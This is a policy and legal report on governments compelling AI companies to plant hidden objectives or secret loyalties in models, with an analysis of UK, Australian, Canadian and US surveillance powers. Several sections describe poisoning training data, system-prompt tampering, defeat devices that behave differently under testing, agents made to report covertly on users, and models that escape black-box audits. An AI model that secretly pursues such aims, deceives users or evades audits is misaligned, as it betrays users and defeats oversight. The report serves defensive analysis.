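# Government-compelled hidden objectives in commercial AI systems

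## What a compelled hidden objective is and where it could sit in an AI product

States have long had the power to make a company alter a product and, in some countries, to forbid the company from disclosing the change. Most known cases involve telephone networks and encrypted messaging. With a compelled hidden objective, the same would happen to an AI system. The model would answer users as usual while also pursuing an aim that a state has required and that the company may not disclose.

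Suppose an interior ministry serves a secret order on a company that sells a chatbot. The ministry wants the names of users who ask about a protest movement, and it wants the chatbot to discourage people from joining. It leaves the method to the company. The engineers could copy the relevant conversations to a server that the ministry can read. They could block questions about the movement and show a generic error message, or secretly instruct the model to describe the movement as violent. They could also retrain the model to steer people away from the movement by whatever means suit the conversation. Each option meets at least part of the order, but they differ greatly in how many employees would find out and what evidence would remain.

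### The terms

A *compelled change* is an alteration to a product that a state requires by law or by a credible threat of legal action. It need not be secret. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple build software to bypass an iPhone's security, and Apple refused in an open letter. The National Law Review recounts that the FBI then bought another company's tool and dropped the case, leaving the legal question unresolved. British and Australian law have a specific instrument for compelling changes, the *technical capability notice*, which orders a company to build or keep a means of assisting the authorities. A *non-disclosure duty* is a legal ban on revealing an order's existence or contents.

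A *hidden objective* is an aim that a model pursues and that nobody has disclosed to its users, auditors or operators (the businesses that build services on it). If the aim advances the interests of a particular actor, it is a *secret loyalty*, and that actor is the *principal*. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) lists hostile states and AI company executives among the possible principals. In this report, the principal is a state. Copying conversations to the ministry is a compelled change but not a hidden objective, because the model plays no part in it.

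*Backdoor* can mean a concealed way to read encrypted data or, in a model, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a particular phrase. A trigger is one kind of *activation condition*, the circumstances in which a hidden behaviour appears. A condition can be much looser than a phrase, such as "the user seems to be a journalist".

An *alignment audit* is an investigation of whether a model has aims other than those its developer states. Auditors may use only the model's inputs and outputs (a *black-box audit*) or also examine its weights and internal activity (a *white-box audit*).

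### The parts of an AI product

Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, many from the public web. In post-training, the developer uses a smaller, chosen set of examples and feedback to shape how the model answers. The result is a file of *weights*, billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to any input.

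The company puts ordinary software around the weights. A *system prompt*, text that users do not normally see, gives the model its standing instructions before each conversation. Filters check incoming messages and outgoing answers. Logs record what happened. In many products the model can also use connected tools, such as email or file storage, and act on the user's behalf. Such a system is called an *agent*.

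Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run and inspect these *open-weight models* on their own machines. The published weights would include a secret change made in training, but not one made to the company's logs, filters or system prompt.

The ministry's order could be carried out in any of these places. The staff column is an estimate based on how software companies usually divide the work.

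| Layer | What the secret change would look like | Who would have to know | What trace it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Software copies conversations about the movement to the ministry | Lawyers and a few infrastructure engineers | Code history, access records, unexplained outgoing data |
| Filters | A classifier blocks the subject and shows a routine error | The team that maintains the classifier | The rule itself, and a pattern of refusals that outsiders can test for |
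| System prompt | A hidden line tells the model to call the movement violent | Everyone who can edit or read the prompt | A readable sentence, which users sometimes coax a model into repeating |
| Connected tools | An agent forwards what it finds in a user's files | Staff who set the agent's instructions and permissions | Outgoing messages and records of tool use |
| Training data | Added examples teach the model to discourage supporters | The people who assemble the data and run the training | The examples, and the record of the training run |
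| Weights | A secretly retrained file replaces the official one | Whoever has authority to release a model | A file that does not match the company's records |

### From secret logging to a trained-in loyalty

Logging requires the least of the company and leaves the model unchanged. Even a white-box audit of the model would not detect it, so the evidence has to come from the company's own systems or from someone who works on them.

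A hidden refusal would use machinery that companies already run in the open. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described a safeguard that moved users to an earlier model if it suspected misuse, as Masnick (2026) reported. A secret order could extend such a mechanism to subjects that nobody announces. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, offers a way to draw the line, borrowed from the law on car emissions. A system contains a defeat device if three conditions hold:

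- some property of the input differs between testing and ordinary use;
- the system's behaviour switches on that property, and neither the model nor its operators declare the switch;
- the system scores better in testing than in use on the test's own criterion φ, so that E_test[φ] − E_use[φ] ≥ Δ for some Δ above zero.

A refusal that gives its reason fails the second condition. The ministry's filter could meet all three conditions even if nobody had taught the system to recognise a test, because no test suite mentions the movement.

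Companies can also show testers a different model from the one they release. Ferrara gives the example of Meta, which in April 2025 submitted one version of Llama 4 Maverick to the public leaderboard LMArena and released another to the public. The submitted version briefly ranked second. Nothing suggests that a state was involved, and LMArena acknowledged the mismatch within days.

Slanted answers can come from the system prompt or from training. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, a catalogue of ways to plant a loyalty, rates a plain-text clause in the system prompt as implausible and a steganographic one, concealed inside innocent-looking text, as much more plausible. That ranking fits an intruder who has to hide from the staff, but a company under government order could use plain text and require the few people who can read it to keep it secret. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider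 consistent political bias the least worrying kind of tampering, because evaluators can expose it by repeatedly asking about sensitive subjects.

A slant in a model's answers could come from a government order, a company's caution, or training text that had already been censored, so finding one does not show what caused it. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI and found them significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, left open whether anyone had designed the models that way.

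When a system is connected to tools, the change can affect what it does as well as what it tells people. In *AI Snitches Get Glitches*, Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026) showed that altering the system prompt is enough to make an agent report covertly on its user, though they knew of no case outside the laboratory. *Kimi Claw*, a memo from the policy institute IAPS, raises a related concern about "always-on" agents hosted by companies subject to Chinese law.

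Training is harder to tamper with from outside. An outsider can plant text on the public web and hope that it reaches pre-training, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that the outsider cannot control whether it survives the developer's filters. Post-training data is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes inside access, which a developer acting under an order already has. Poisoning can also take little data. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents put a backdoor into models of up to 13 billion parameters.

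The training examples are probably the best evidence of a trained-in change. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that monitoring the dataset reliably identified poisoned samples, while auditors who could only question the finished model mostly failed. But someone reading the data may still see nothing odd. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which models developed a fondness for the United Kingdom even though every overt reference to the country had been filtered out of the dataset. Such a fondness is much less than a plan to serve a government.

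Banerjee and Aarne recommend using checksums to detect a swapped weights file. A checksum is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it reveals any substitution. The developer would normally compute and check these fingerprints.

The number of people who would have to keep a compelled objective secret may be falling. According to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, AI now writes more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. If AI agents do most of the work of a compelled change, fewer employees could object or leak. But someone still has to instruct the agents, and *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that those instructions must be in something close to ordinary language and specific enough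 to direct the work. They would therefore be rather good evidence for anyone who obtained the logs.

### How widely a loyalty activates and how freely the model acts

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* briefly describes. *Activation breadth* ranges from a narrow trigger that the attacker defines to a model that continuously judges whether it is the right moment to act. *Action space breadth* ranges from one action fixed in advance to any action the model thinks will serve the principal.

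In the ministry's case, a model that gives one scripted warning when a user types the movement's name has a narrow trigger and a narrow range of actions. If the model instead chose its own response to the name, such as a discouraging anecdote for one user and a wrong meeting time for another, the trigger would still be narrow but the range of actions would be broad. A model that checked every conversation for signs of sympathy with the movement, and gave the same scripted warning whenever it found them, would have a broad trigger and a narrow range of actions. A model that is broad in both respects looks for chances to advance the objective in every conversation and decides how to act on each one.

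The narrowest hidden objectives are close to ordinary backdoors, where the attacker fixes both the trigger and the response. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that with a broad objective, the attacker instead supplies a goal and the model works out the behaviour. To do this, the model must represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, spot opportunities, and weigh the risk of getting caught. The author expects this to need considerably more training data than a simple backdoor, which would leave more to detect.

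Researchers have already trained narrow loyalties into open-weight models. Whether anyone can reliably build broad loyalties is less clear. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for a principal, but expected this to change soon. It may already be changing. By November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues were quoting an assessment that AI agents inside companies plausibly had "the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments".

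A broad loyalty could also spill over into behaviour the attacker didn't intend. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the hypothetical example of an attempt to tilt a model towards North Korea's leader that teaches it to support authoritarian regimes in general, which would reveal the loyalty. The essay adds that there is little evidence so far that spillover hinders attackers. Even so, a ministry that wanted predictable behaviour, and wanted to check that it had got it, would have good reason to ask for a narrow loyalty.

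### Infiltration, cooperation and published rules

*Infiltration* puts a foreign intelligence service inside the company without the company's knowledge. Banerjee and Aarne open with a scenario set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives steal engineers' credentials, learn how the company filters its data, and flood public code repositories with text designed to pass the filters. The resulting coding agent inserts subtle flaws when it detects American software. Nine months later, the company's own researchers discover the sabotage and the crisis becomes public. If a government had instead compelled the company to build in the flaws, the researchers might still find them, but the legal department might forbid them from disclosing what they found.

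*Voluntary cooperation* can look similar from outside, because officials get earlier or greater access to a model than the public does. In CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, OpenAI and Anthropic describe giving models to government researchers, who found new vulnerabilities. Both companies announced this work publicly. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* sorts state interventions into hard governance, soft governance, investment, procurement and informal influence. A binding order is hard governance, but informal influence can also become compulsion if a company has reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

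*Published rules on content* may be as coercive as a secret order. A law can require a chatbot to refuse certain subjects, and a developer can write a preference into its model spec, the document that sets out how its model should behave. Users can then read the rule, complain about it or choose another product. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with such open loyalties, and that secret ones need technical defences because their makers design them to escape scrutiny.

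Those technical defences mostly assume a developer who wants to find the problem. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* makes the same assumption by defining a secret loyalty as one hidden from the developer too. Forethought's threat model in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists company insiders, misaligned AI systems and outside attackers such as foreign powers. Banerjee and Aarne describe states gaining access through hacking, recruited insiders, compromised suppliers and deception. Neither account includes a developer carrying out a lawful order.

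When the developer makes the change itself, several of the usual protections weaken. The developer holds the logs, training records and checksums, and may not share their contents with outsiders. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as business need and influence internal reviews. An executive under government orders could use all of these powers to comply. Later training might erase a loyalty planted by an intruder, but a developer can put it back in each new version. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts dismissing the culprit among the defender's advantages, but that does not work when the culprit is a government.

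The essay's suggestion of having models from rival companies check one another is a better defense, but only if the companies answer to different states, because one government could serve the same order on every developer in its territory. But defenders do have a short list of suspects, since the likely principal is a state with legal power over the company.

### What is publicly known

As of December 2026, no state is publicly known to have secretly ordered a company to train a hidden objective into a commercial model. The nearest known acts were public. In February 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defense, to make Anthropic provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the company was refusing to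 allow uses in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

In June a presidential directive barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, and the company took both offline to comply. Two weeks later OpenAI restricted the release of its own new model at President Trump's request, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI said it was phasing the release because it was uncertain about the model's risks. No legal threat against OpenAI is public, so this counts as cooperation, though the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. These disputes were about who could use a model and for what, and none involved a hidden objective.

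The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because a non-disclosure duty would keep companies from revealing them. But such secrecy sometimes fails. Britain's 2025 notice to Apple over encrypted iCloud data, for example, reached the press within weeks. The lack of known cases is probably stronger evidence against trained-in loyalties, which would usually need the help of several teams, than against secret logging, which a handful of engineers could set up and keep to themselves.

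## British, Australian and Canadian powers to order secret capabilities

Britain and Australia let officials order a company to build a means of access into its product and keep it secret, and Canada's government has proposed a similar power. Lawmakers designed all three schemes to help police and intelligence agencies obtain data, so they fit secret logging quite well but fit training a model to steer its users much less well, though a few clauses are worded loosely enough that someone could argue they cover it.

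### What a British notice can require

Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* gives the home secretary two main ways to make a company change a product. The better known is the technical capability notice, under section 253. The home secretary can give one to a "relevant operator", which means a postal operator, a telecommunications operator or anyone who proposes to become either, including companies outside Britain.

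Section 261 defines "telecommunications operator" to include far more than phone companies. The term covers anyone who offers people in Britain a service that helps them create, manage or store communications sent over a network, including communications between a person and a machine. The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* extends the definition to companies whose systems are wholly abroad, if someone else uses those systems to serve British customers.

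A notice from the home secretary can impose only obligations set out in regulations. The UK government's draft *Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2017* went to both Houses of Parliament for approval. The Act lets such regulations cover, among other things, the facilities a company provides, the security of its service and the removal of encryption that the company itself applied. A notice must also be necessary to ensure that the company can help with a "relevant authorisation", which means a warrant for interception, hacking (which the Act calls equipment interference) or bulk collection, or a demand for communications data, the record of who contacted whom and when. Officials need this separate authorisation to use the capability that the notice creates.

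The national security notice, in section 252, has looser limits. It can require a telecommunications operator in the United Kingdom to take any "specified steps" the home secretary considers necessary for national security. Part 9 of the Act gives examples, such as providing services that help an intelligence agency work more effectively, but they are not exhaustive. The main purpose of the notice cannot be something that needs a warrant. Anything the notice requires the company to do counts as lawful "for all purposes".

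If the interior ministry from the previous section worked under British law, a technical capability notice could cover its demand for the names of users who ask about the protest movement, provided officials also had a warrant. The notice could not cover the demand that the chatbot discourage people from joining, because none of the relevant authorisations is for changing what people think. A national security notice is the only instrument whose wording might be broad enough for that. The home secretary would have to conclude that the steering was necessary for national security and proportionate, and a judge would have to accept both conclusions.

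### Approval, review and secrecy

Before seeking a judicial commissioner's approval, the home secretary must consult the company and weigh the likely benefits, the number of users, the technical feasibility and the cost. The commissioner, who is a judge, then reviews necessity and proportionality using the principles of judicial review. Roughly, the commissioner asks whether the home secretary's conclusion was lawful and rational, which is an easier test to meet than whether the commissioner would have reached the same conclusion. If the commissioner refuses, the home secretary can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the commissioners' office, to decide.

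A company that objects can refer the notice back for review. The home secretary must then consult a Technical Advisory Board about the practicalities and a commissioner about proportionality, and both must let the company give evidence. The company does not have to comply during the review, but Parliament has added a rule that it must not make any change in that time that would reduce its ability to assist. A chatbot company that was about to encrypt conversations so that its own staff could not read them would have to wait. Notices now lapse after two years unless the home secretary adds to them or renews them with fresh approval.

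Section 255 forbids the company, and anyone "employed or engaged" for its business, from revealing the existence or contents of a notice without the home secretary's permission. That wording is wide enough to include contractors. The same section lets the home secretary enforce the duty through civil proceedings, for example by seeking an injunction. Against a company abroad, the home secretary can go to court only if the notice relates to interception or communications data. The home secretary could give a Californian developer a notice that related solely to hacking warrants, but the Act provides no way to enforce it there.

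The 2024 reforms also created a third instrument, the notification notice. Section 21 of the amending Act lets the home secretary require an operator to report planned changes of specified kinds. According to the government's *Policy statement on draft regulations for the notification of proposed changes* (2024), the notices are for operators that provide, or might provide, lawful access of "significant operational value", and give officials time to work out how a change would affect that access. The industry body techUK objected in *The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill* that the list of services would be private and different for each company. The think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to UK Home Office Codes of Practice* (2025), wanted to limit the duty to changes that demonstrably and significantly affect access. A notification notice does not order a change to a product, but AI companies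 replace their models every few months, so a company that received one might have to brief the Home Office before many of its releases.

### A chatbot, an email agent and a published model

A hosted chatbot probably falls within the British definitions, because the user sends messages over a network to a machine and the company stores them. A technical capability notice could therefore require the company to keep conversations in readable form and hand them over under a warrant.

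An *AI agent that reads email* is an easier case, since it is built to manage communications. It may also have access to messages after the user's device has decrypted them, so officials could use an order to the agent's provider to obtain text that the email company cannot read. They might also want the agent to search a suspect's files and forward what it finds. That looks more like equipment interference than interception, so it would fall into the enforcement gap if the provider were abroad.

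A *published open-weight model* is the hardest to fit under the Act. When someone runs downloaded weights on their own machine, the publisher carries and stores nothing for them, so there is no stream of communications to keep open. But the Act defines operators by what they do, so a developer that also runs a hosted chatbot is probably an operator because of the chatbot. If the company was in Britain, the government could then try to use a national security notice to cover its other work. An order to alter the weights would be strange, because the developer could not recall the altered file and anyone in the world could examine it.

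### Apple and Advanced Data Protection

The best publicly documented British notice is the one given to Apple. Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional iCloud setting that creates encryption keys on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read the user's backups, photos or notes even with a warrant. In January 2025 the Home Office ordered Apple to keep the ability to read them. According to court papers described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the order applied to users worldwide and required Apple to remove protection where "reasonably practicable".

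The Washington Post revealed the order on 7 February, and later that month Apple withdrew ADP from Britain. New users could no longer turn it on. Existing users would have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, though MacRumors reported on 19 November 2026 that there was still no deadline, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), an article from the community site anoni.net. The withdrawal gave the Home Office no data on users elsewhere, but Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, judges that it effectively amounted to compliance for British users.

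Apple could not tell customers about the notice, but it could tell them it had withdrawn a feature, and they could guess why. An AI company might have no feature to withdraw. If it already stores conversations in a form its staff can read, an order to keep doing so would change nothing that users could see.

Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, wrote that such a demand would be a "clear and egregious violation" of Americans' privacy and would give hostile hackers a weakness to exploit. President Trump told The Spectator that it was like something "you hear about with China".

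Meanwhile Apple had gone to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office asked the judges to keep the whole case secret and to leave the hearing off the public list. The judges called holding a hearing without telling the public "a truly extraordinary step" and listed it without names. Their ruling of 7 April 2025, *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, made public the parties' names and the power at issue, but did not confirm that a notice existed.

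The tribunal then planned to hear the legal arguments on "assumed facts", with the parties arguing as if a notice existed. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty had brought their own claim with two individuals. Privacy International complained in *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders* that the parties were having to keep up a fiction. The tribunal also refused to let WhatsApp join the case.

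In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. On 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, which accounts suggested covered only British users. (A Reuters story, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, dates the new order to July.) On 6 October the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim, with both sides' agreement, because of a "change in circumstances". Apple brought a second claim in July 2026.

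Shortly before the next hearing, two members of the US Congress wrote to the tribunal. Their letter, which the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) quotes in its judgment, said Apple had told Congress that Britain had let the company brief the US attorney general, the vice president and their staff, but had explicitly forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. If that is right, a British minister was deciding which branches of the US government Apple could talk to.

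### The judgment of 19 November 2026

The Home Office still refused to confirm or deny that a notice existed. On 19 November three judges ruled that the parties could confirm its existence in open court, and the judges confirmed it themselves.

The tribunal's rules forbid any disclosure that would harm national security. In April 2025 the judges said that they must accept the home secretary's assessment of harm unless it was irrational or otherwise legally flawed. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) explains that the tribunal later made its deference to the minister depend on whether courts could have "confidence without reservation", and tested the Home Office's claims against the evidence.

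Several things undermined those claims. The Times had reported that Home Office sources confirmed the order, and the Financial Times had quoted senior officials. The Home Office said it had investigated and found no source, but gave no details. The judges inferred that the government had authorised the briefings. The government had also let Apple brief American officials, so it had departed from its own policy more than once. It had produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had done damage.

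The judges wrote that by then "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" knew about the notice. They also noted that Google's chatbot would answer the question (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They considered the gap between strong suspicion and official confirmation "a distinction without a difference" in this case (KBY Technologies, 2026, *Tribunal Rules Apple Notice Cannot Stay Secret*).

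Those reasons depend heavily on the leaks, so the judgment would give much less support for disclosing a notice that had not been leaked. Martin points out that the government can also still settle or withdraw from a case to avoid confirming that a notice exists.

The judges did not decide whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret. They accepted that publishing all the material would harm national security, and postponed deciding which details could be published. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple is challenging the notice on five grounds, and Stanciuc reports that the tribunal can decide two of them entirely in public: whether the power extends to interception outside Britain, and whether the government can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. Apple also argues that the notice interferes disproportionately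 with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights.

The ground about security could matter a good deal to AI companies. If the government wins on it, a notice might stop a company from offering a chatbot whose conversations the company cannot read. If Apple wins, ministers would find it harder to use notices to block such designs.

### Australia's requests and notices

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 added a scheme for industry assistance to the Telecommunications Act 1997. It has three instruments.

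| Instrument | Who issues it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | Police and intelligence agencies | Asks for voluntary help |
| Technical assistance notice | ASIO (the domestic security service) or a police or anti-corruption agency | Compels help that the company can already give |
| Technical capability notice | The attorney-general, with the communications minister's approval | Compels the company to build a new capability |

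The scheme applies to a "designated communications provider". The term covers anyone who provides an electronic service with at least one user in Australia, which plainly includes a hosted chatbot or an email agent. It also covers anyone who develops or updates software for use with such a service. That could easily include a developer that publishes open weights, so Australian law applies more clearly to open-weight models than British law does.

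Section 317E lists the acts that an agency can seek, including removing a form of electronic protection, handing over technical information, installing software, giving access to a service, and modifying or replacing a service. A capability notice cannot require a company to build a new means of removing electronic protection. A notice also cannot replace a warrant where the law would otherwise require one.

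The list includes concealing that a covert operation has taken place, but the Act excludes false or misleading statements and dishonest conduct from that item. The drafters were presumably thinking of what a company's staff might tell a customer, but a chatbot also produces statements. If a user asked an altered model whether it was reporting on them and it answered no, a court would have to decide whether the company had made a false statement. The exclusion might allow an order to log users silently but not an order to train the model to deny the logging.

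In Australia, a person who discloses a request or notice without authority can face up to five years in prison, which is harsher than the civil proceedings used in Britain. Companies may publish how many they have received over a period of at least six months. The government's annual reports list seven voluntary requests in the scheme's first seven months and 11 in the year to June 2020, with no compulsory notices in either period. Those counts exclude ASIO, whose figures are classified. They also predate commercial chatbots, so they don't show how agencies might treat an AI company.

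### Is a model trained against one target a "systemic weakness"?

Australia's main safeguard is a ban on making a company build a "systemic weakness" into a form of electronic protection, or leave one unrepaired. The term covers a weakness that affects a whole class of technology, but excludes one introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person. Even a selective weakness breaks the ban if it is likely to jeopardise the security of anyone else's information.

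Suppose an agency wanted an email agent to behave normally for everyone except one suspect, whose messages it would secretly forward. The government could argue that the weakness is selective. The Act treats a service as a target technology to the extent that a particular person uses it, and only the suspect would activate the behaviour. The company could answer that all its customers use the same weights, so the change is in everybody's product. It could add that the trigger might misfire on a person with a similar name, or that a criminal might discover it and use it to steal someone else's email.

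The company seems to have the stronger argument, mainly because of the rule about other people's information. Much would depend on how reliably the behaviour stayed confined to the suspect, which the company would have to measure. An agency could avoid much of this difficulty by asking for a separately trained copy of the model, which the company would serve only to the suspect's account. A court would more readily call this approach selective, and it would be harder to discover because outside testers would never receive the altered copy.

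All of this applies only if the change weakens electronic protection, which includes things like encryption and passwords. Training a model to talk a suspect out of attending a rally leaves both intact, so the ban would probably not apply. The obstacle would be the order's purpose, because compulsory notices must serve aims such as enforcing the law on serious crime or safeguarding national security, and the agency would have to explain how its persuasion did that.

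### Canada's bill

Canada's government introduced its version in June 2025 as part of Bill C-2, a large bill mostly about border security. The relevant part would cover "electronic service providers". The bill defines an electronic service as one that involves creating, storing, processing, transmitting or making available information in digital form. A chatbot and an email agent clearly qualify, and a site that offers model weights for download probably does too.

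Under the bill, regulations would set standing duties for "core providers", and the public safety minister could issue orders to other providers and forbid them to disclose the orders. A provider would not have to introduce a "systemic vulnerability" into its electronic protections. But the government could define that term later by regulation, so it would largely decide how much this safeguard limits its own powers.

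In October 2025 the Canadian government moved many of the border and immigration measures in Bill C-2 into a separate bill, C-12. The access powers stayed in C-2 and did not advance with those measures.

### The case for these powers and the case against

Governments defend these powers mainly as a way to fight serious crime. After the November judgment, a British spokesperson told Martin that terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals could not operate "beyond the reach of the law". The spokesperson said that a judge can authorise a search of a suspect's home, car or parcels, and that "the online world is no different". The government also says that it has no direct access to a company's systems, and that the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability it had used for years to help the police. Police forces say that end-to-end encryption especially hampers their work on child sexual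 abuse.

Another argument for lawful access is that, without it, agencies may turn to hacking suspects' devices, which gives them a reason to keep software flaws secret instead of getting them fixed. Two senior technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, made this point in 2018, according to The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*. They also expected the details of any access scheme to become public, and did not think criminals would switch services when that happened. If they were right, officials lose less from openness than the Home Office has claimed.

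Critics reply that anyone who finds a weakness built for the police can use it. Apple says it has never built a backdoor or master key and never will. Privacy International challenges the notice regime's secrecy and also disputes that the regime as a whole is lawful or necessary. Andrew Dwyer, an information security lecturer whom Martin quotes, objects to treating a notice like a live operation when it can take encryption away from millions of people.

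The security argument against such orders is weaker for an ordinary hosted chatbot, because the company can already read the conversations and an order to keep doing so creates no new vulnerability. The objection about privacy and secrecy still applies, and is arguably stronger, because people tell chatbots things they would not put in an email. The security argument applies in full to a model trained to leak data when triggered.

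The safeguards the British government cites suit logging much better than they suit a trained-in aim. Officials need further authorisation each time they want someone's logged data, so there is a second check after the notice. A model trained to pursue an aim would act on it in every suitable conversation without further authorisation. The main check would be the judicial commissioner's approval of the notice, and the Act does not require anyone to test how the altered model behaves before the company releases it.

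## What United States law can and cannot compel

The United States has no equivalent of the technical capability notice. Officials who want a company's help must use older powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as tapping phones and keeping defence factories supplied. The powers with the strictest secrecy rules are for collecting communications and customer records. The Defense Production Act is worded more loosely, and a government lawyer might try to stretch it to cover retraining a model, but it contains no general non-disclosure duty.

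### Section 702 directives

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification setting out their procedures, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews it in secret. The two officials then send directives to companies, and the agencies do not need a court order for each target. The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

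A directive under section 702 can demand broad assistance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2022 FISC ECSP Opinion* (2023) quotes one that required a company to provide "all information, facilities, or assistance" the government needed. A related part of the U.S. Code, which protects companies from lawsuits over such help, defines assistance to include information, facilities "or another form of assistance". Neither phrase rules out writing code. But under section 702, the help must be for acquiring communications, keep the acquisition secret, and interfere as little as possible with the target's service.

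The company in the 2022 opinion argued that it was not an "electronic communication service provider", the only kind of business that can receive a directive. It won, both initially and on appeal. In 2024, Congress responded by widening the definition to include "any other service provider" with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications, with exceptions for places like hotels and restaurants.

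The law firm ZwillGen objected that the new text dropped the word "communication" and made access to equipment enough for a provider to be covered. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that opposed the change, argued that the wording covered almost every American business. The Senate Intelligence Committee called the change a "technical modification" in the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement on the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024). The Justice Department promised to apply the new text only to the type of provider in the court case, but that promise is not in the statute.

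A company that hosts a chatbot probably fell within the old definition, which included businesses that offer computer storage or processing to the public. The change matters more for data centres that run other companies' models, because officials could serve a directive on the data centre instead of the developer. If the data centre's staff could read the conversations, the developer might never find out.

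Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives stay binding until they expire and that companies keep their protection from lawsuits. A company can still challenge a directive before the surveillance court, which can hold the company in contempt if it disobeys an order to comply. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the current authority ends on 17 March 2027. Supporters wanted to renew the section through the annual defence bill, but as of mid-November Congress had not decided whether to include it.

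If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need a separate FISA order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Those orders have nearly the same wording on the assistance a company must give. A permanent lapse would therefore greatly reduce the number of people whose chats the government could collect, but would hardly change what a company might have to do for each of them.

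### Wiretap orders

In a criminal case, investigators need a judge's order to intercept communications as they happen. The judge must find probable cause of one of the crimes listed in the statute and conclude that ordinary methods have failed or would probably fail. Each order lasts up to 30 days. It can require a service provider, a landlord or any "other person" to give the technical assistance needed to intercept unobtrusively and with "a minimum of interference" with the service. The provider may not reveal the wiretap. The target normally gets notice within 90 days after the wiretap ends, although a judge can postpone the notice.

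The leading case on how much interference the law allows involved an in-car system that let drivers call for help. The system's operator could also open a line to a stolen car and listen to the people inside. The FBI obtained court orders to use this feature on a suspect. While the FBI listened, the driver could not use the rest of the system, and pressing the emergency button would not have connected the driver to the operator.

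In *The Company v. United States* (2003), a federal appeals court in California ruled against the FBI by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the wiretap law covered the company and that a court could order it to help. But they found that the order had disabled the company's emergency road service, which was more than the minimum of interference the law allowed.

That reasoning offers users of AI systems little protection from secret logging. The court asked whether the service still worked, and a chatbot works just as well when the company copies its conversations. An order to make an email agent secretly forward a suspect's messages might also pass that test, if the agent still handled the mail properly. An order that made the agent lose messages or give bad advice would be much harder to defend.

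### The 1994 limits on dictating design

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) requires telephone companies to build networks that police can tap. In 2005, regulators extended it to broadband providers and some internet calling services. CALEA exempts "information services", a category that very likely includes chatbots, so an AI company has no standing duty under it to make its product tappable.

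The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act does not authorise agencies to require or prohibit "any specific design" of equipment, services or features. It also does not require a carrier to decrypt a customer's messages unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it.

Lawyers disagree about how far these limits extend. The Justice Department has read them as limits on CALEA alone, which leave a judge free to order a design change under another law. Apple argued that Congress had considered how much design help companies must give the police and had deliberately exempted companies like Apple. Apple's reading would give AI companies strong protection, while the government's would rule out only one of several legal routes to compelling a design change.

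### Lavabit

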